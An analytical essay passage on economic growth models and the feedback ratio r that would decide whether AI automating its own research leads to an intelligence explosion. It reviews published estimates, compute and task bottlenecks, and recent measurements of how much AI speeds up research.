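In a 2019 essay, "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, linked this loop to the old curves for population and output. He argued that the loop between people and ideas in Kremer's model broke around 1960, because families had begun to have fewer children than they could feed, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Machines such as tractors took over much of the work but couldn't invent anything, whereas AI might. A company that can buy computing power and run AI researchers on it turns money into research, much as extra food once led to more inventors.

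Alexander called parts of the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano. He was wrong that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or medieval Burgundy, using the data of the time, would have put the singularity in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. A simple hyperbola through Roodman's output figures for the last millennium BCE reaches infinity in about 400 CE. The figures for the first millennium CE give about 2850, and those for 1000 to 1700 give about 2000. This error doesn't undermine his argument about AI, which depends on the feedback loop and not on the predicted date.

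Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving puts the break earlier, at about 1880. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour, capital and technology were all accumulable until the break, when labour ceased to be, and the other two were not enough to keep growth accelerating. AI systems that could do any job would make labour accumulable again, because firms could spend their output on more of these systems.

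The effect is strong if machines do all the work, including building more machines. If the stock of machines grows by 5% a year, it can grow by 10% a year once technology has doubled what each machine produces. Growth then speeds up as long as technology improves at all, even if each new idea takes far more effort than the last. This is why many ordinary growth models, including some built to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth when Davidson lets machines replace workers completely. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

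### The feedback equation

Economists often describe the growth of technology, A, with the equation

growth rate of A = δR^λ / A^β.

R is research effort and δ sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that the same effort produces by 2^β. Solomonoff and Kremer in effect set β to zero.

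Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A stand for the efficiency of their software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, growth speeds up and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down but never stops. The model is Sandberg's general equation with φ equal to 1 + λ − β.

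Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, that is about 87% as long for r = 1.2 and about 15% longer for r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Fifth | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
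| All doublings together | infinite | infinite | 46 months |

Small differences in r near 1 therefore decide between a slowdown and a singularity, although the first few doublings look much alike.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the balance with a toy example. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doublings need 6 and then 18 papers, the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, and the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they need 3 and then 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, all later doublings also fit within the first eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.63 in the first and about 1.7 in the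 second.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on λ and β separately. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1 in their examples, so when r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes only 23% longer at the same r.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe AI systems doing all the research on fixed hardware, so researchers estimate r from human research. If technology and effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that technology grows r times as fast as effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort.

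"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, contains the best-known measurements of this kind. It found that keeping up Moore's law had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, it estimated β at about 3, with λ set to 1, which makes r about one third. But r can be high even where ideas are getting harder to find. For chips it was about 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings.

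For software the estimates fall closer to 1. Forethought collects several from Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image recognition estimate has a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures omit improvements made to a model after training and gains in ability rather than efficiency. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They had little data for any of these adjustments, which are at least as large as the gap between most of the estimates and 1.

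The newest estimate is almost exactly 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, took the growth of research staff at leading AI companies as 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.4-fold. Software efficiency grew at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency figure pools four measurements, and they would give very different results if each stood alone:

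| Measure of software efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on larger scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli also argues that a high r is not enough for an explosion. AI also has to improve fast enough in both efficiency (doing its research tasks with less compute) and capability (doing more of the tasks). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

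To estimate the second condition, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its test set to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still done by people. Capability passed the threshold with a ratio of 3.45. One input to the mechanism therefore comes from a fitted curve, and the calculation assumes that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tests.

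In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this figure reflects only the spread of the published estimates within one model and is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs cause the uncertainty. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

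### Computing power and unautomated tasks

The last row of the table points to the most serious objection. AI researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, and all the data on past software progress come from periods when the supply of computing power was growing fast. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that work better at larger scale. If so, software progress would slow sharply once the supply of computing power stopped growing. Epoch AI also argues in the same article that earlier studies probably underestimated software progress, which would raise r, so the two corrections have opposite effects.

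Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from leading AI companies to test whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. In one version of their model the two can, and extra AI researchers would keep progress going on fixed hardware. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of the largest current models. In that version the two are strong complements, and extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. The data don't show which version is right.

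Forethought offers several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The last reply is the weakest, because a change that helps only at large scale may look worthless in a small test.

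*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds equipment and physical labour to the equation for ideas and gives thinking 70% of the weight, based on the share of research spending that goes on wages. If the physical part stays fixed, AI effort counts only to the power 0.7, and r has to exceed about 1.43 instead of 1. Most of the software estimates above would then fall short, though the paper considers technology as a whole, where laboratories and factories matter more than in software.

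Training time is a related obstacle, since the largest models take months to train. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still allow a model ten times larger. On this argument, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it, as long as efficiency keeps improving.

Tasks that AI cannot do may limit research output even if computing power is unlimited. The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how investment in computing power, automation and economic growth affect one another. With that value, automating half of all research tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, and automating 90% at most about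 370-fold. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

These ceilings allow a large acceleration, but it will end unless the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which research in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. The result depends mostly on that condition, and economists have little evidence on how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

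Two METR researchers and seven other economists reviewed most of these bottlenecks in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" (2026). METR (2026) reports that they found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The link they were least sure of was how much an increase in ability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

### How much AI speeds up research now

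Researchers can already measure part of the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI raised their output about fourfold.

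Self-reports like these should be treated with caution. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, but programmers may well still misjudge their own speed. Anthropic itself cites METR's work on this point and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

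Tests with a fixed goal avoid that problem. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The multiple depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so the result does not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times faster.

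AI systems have also begun to do whole projects. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of a known performance gap they closed. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

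Models are still weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

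None of these measurements gives the value of r. If AI raises research effort fourfold, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, progress doubles in speed. But by the time A has doubled once, ideas are twice as hard to find and progress has slowed to its original speed. To maintain the speed-up, effort has to keep rising as the software improves. A large initial speed-up can therefore occur whether r is above or below 1.

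Anthropic also reports that code review has become a bottleneck, because people now struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it. It compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the steps that have not been sped up limit the overall pace.

### Physical limits, adoption and deliberate slowing

Software cannot improve forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson accept this and expect any explosion to level off in an S-curve, but they argue that the ceiling need not be close when AI first matches human researchers. Human ability varies widely and shows no sign of a natural maximum. AI systems also use far more computation in training than a person's brain does by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. They give reasons to expect some distance to the ceiling but, like Modis in his forecasts, no estimate of how much.

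Slow adoption is a stronger objection to explosive economic growth than to a takeoff in AI itself, because a laboratory can automate its own software research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Factories, mines, drug trials and regulators all take time, but these delays would mostly affect what happens after AI progress has sped up. Coefficient Giving replies that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be enormous, that a single country could go first, and that China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year for four decades, about a third of the explosive rate of 30%. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but stressed that he had spent little time on the question. He also accepted that the slow-moving signs Nordhaus found were a reason to doubt explosive growth within the next couple of decades.

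People could also choose to slow the loop. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a post on automating its own research, said it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself while staying aligned with human intentions. If Tadepalli's estimate of r is right, cutting the return on efficiency research by about 6% would bring r down to 1 and rule out an explosion in that model. Such a policy would be hard to design, because nobody knows r to within 6%.

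### What the historical curves add

Some authors use the long record only to show that growth can change speed. Coefficient Giving notes that world output growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Anyone who had dismissed growth rates higher than any seen before would have been wrong each time. Without the fitted curves, this argument gives no date like Roodman's 2047, and the early steps become doubtful. But nobody disputes the rise from well under 1% before 1700 to more than 3% in the twentieth century. That one clear example of growth moving to a new level shows that such a change is possible, but not that another is due.

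Alexander's version relies more on history. In it, the loop between people and ideas made growth accelerate in the past, and AI would restore that loop. If Garfinkel is right that the figures before 1700 are compatible with no acceleration, this version loses its main evidence that the loop was ever strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Modern estimates cannot fill that gap, because they put the old loop, in which higher output led to more people and so to more research, close to the borderline between exponential and accelerating growth. In Kremer's model, if land earns a third of output, population rises as A³, and research effort rises with it. With λ at 1 and β at 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern economy, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is exponential. If land earns a quarter of output,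 effort rises as A⁴ and growth accelerates. Davidson concluded from his models that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if higher output had still led to more people. The existing figures for early growth are too poor to test that conclusion.

The argument from the mechanism alone, which Eth and Davidson make for software and Tadepalli makes in more detail, does not depend on curves fitted to historical data such as ancient populations, because it uses data on AI and computing from recent decades. Davidson's overall estimate of a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century is nearly as independent of those fits. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then leads to explosive growth. The second figure draws partly on models fitted to modern growth, in which machines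 replace workers.

But the mechanism, like the 1960 equation, relies on a constant that may change. Tadepalli's range of 0.45 to 2.52 allows for errors in the inputs but assumes that r stays the same as software improves and AI takes over research from people. The data come from a period when people did nearly all the research and computing power grew several-fold a year. An r slightly above 1 today could drop below 1 after a few doublings, and the date at which the equation reaches infinity would then be no more meaningful than the 1960 equation's date of 13 November 2026.

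The missing numbers already exist, unlike the ancient population figures. AI companies know how fast their software is improving, how much computing power their experiments use and how much of the research AI does. Researchers at METR have published a list of the figures they want the companies to release.
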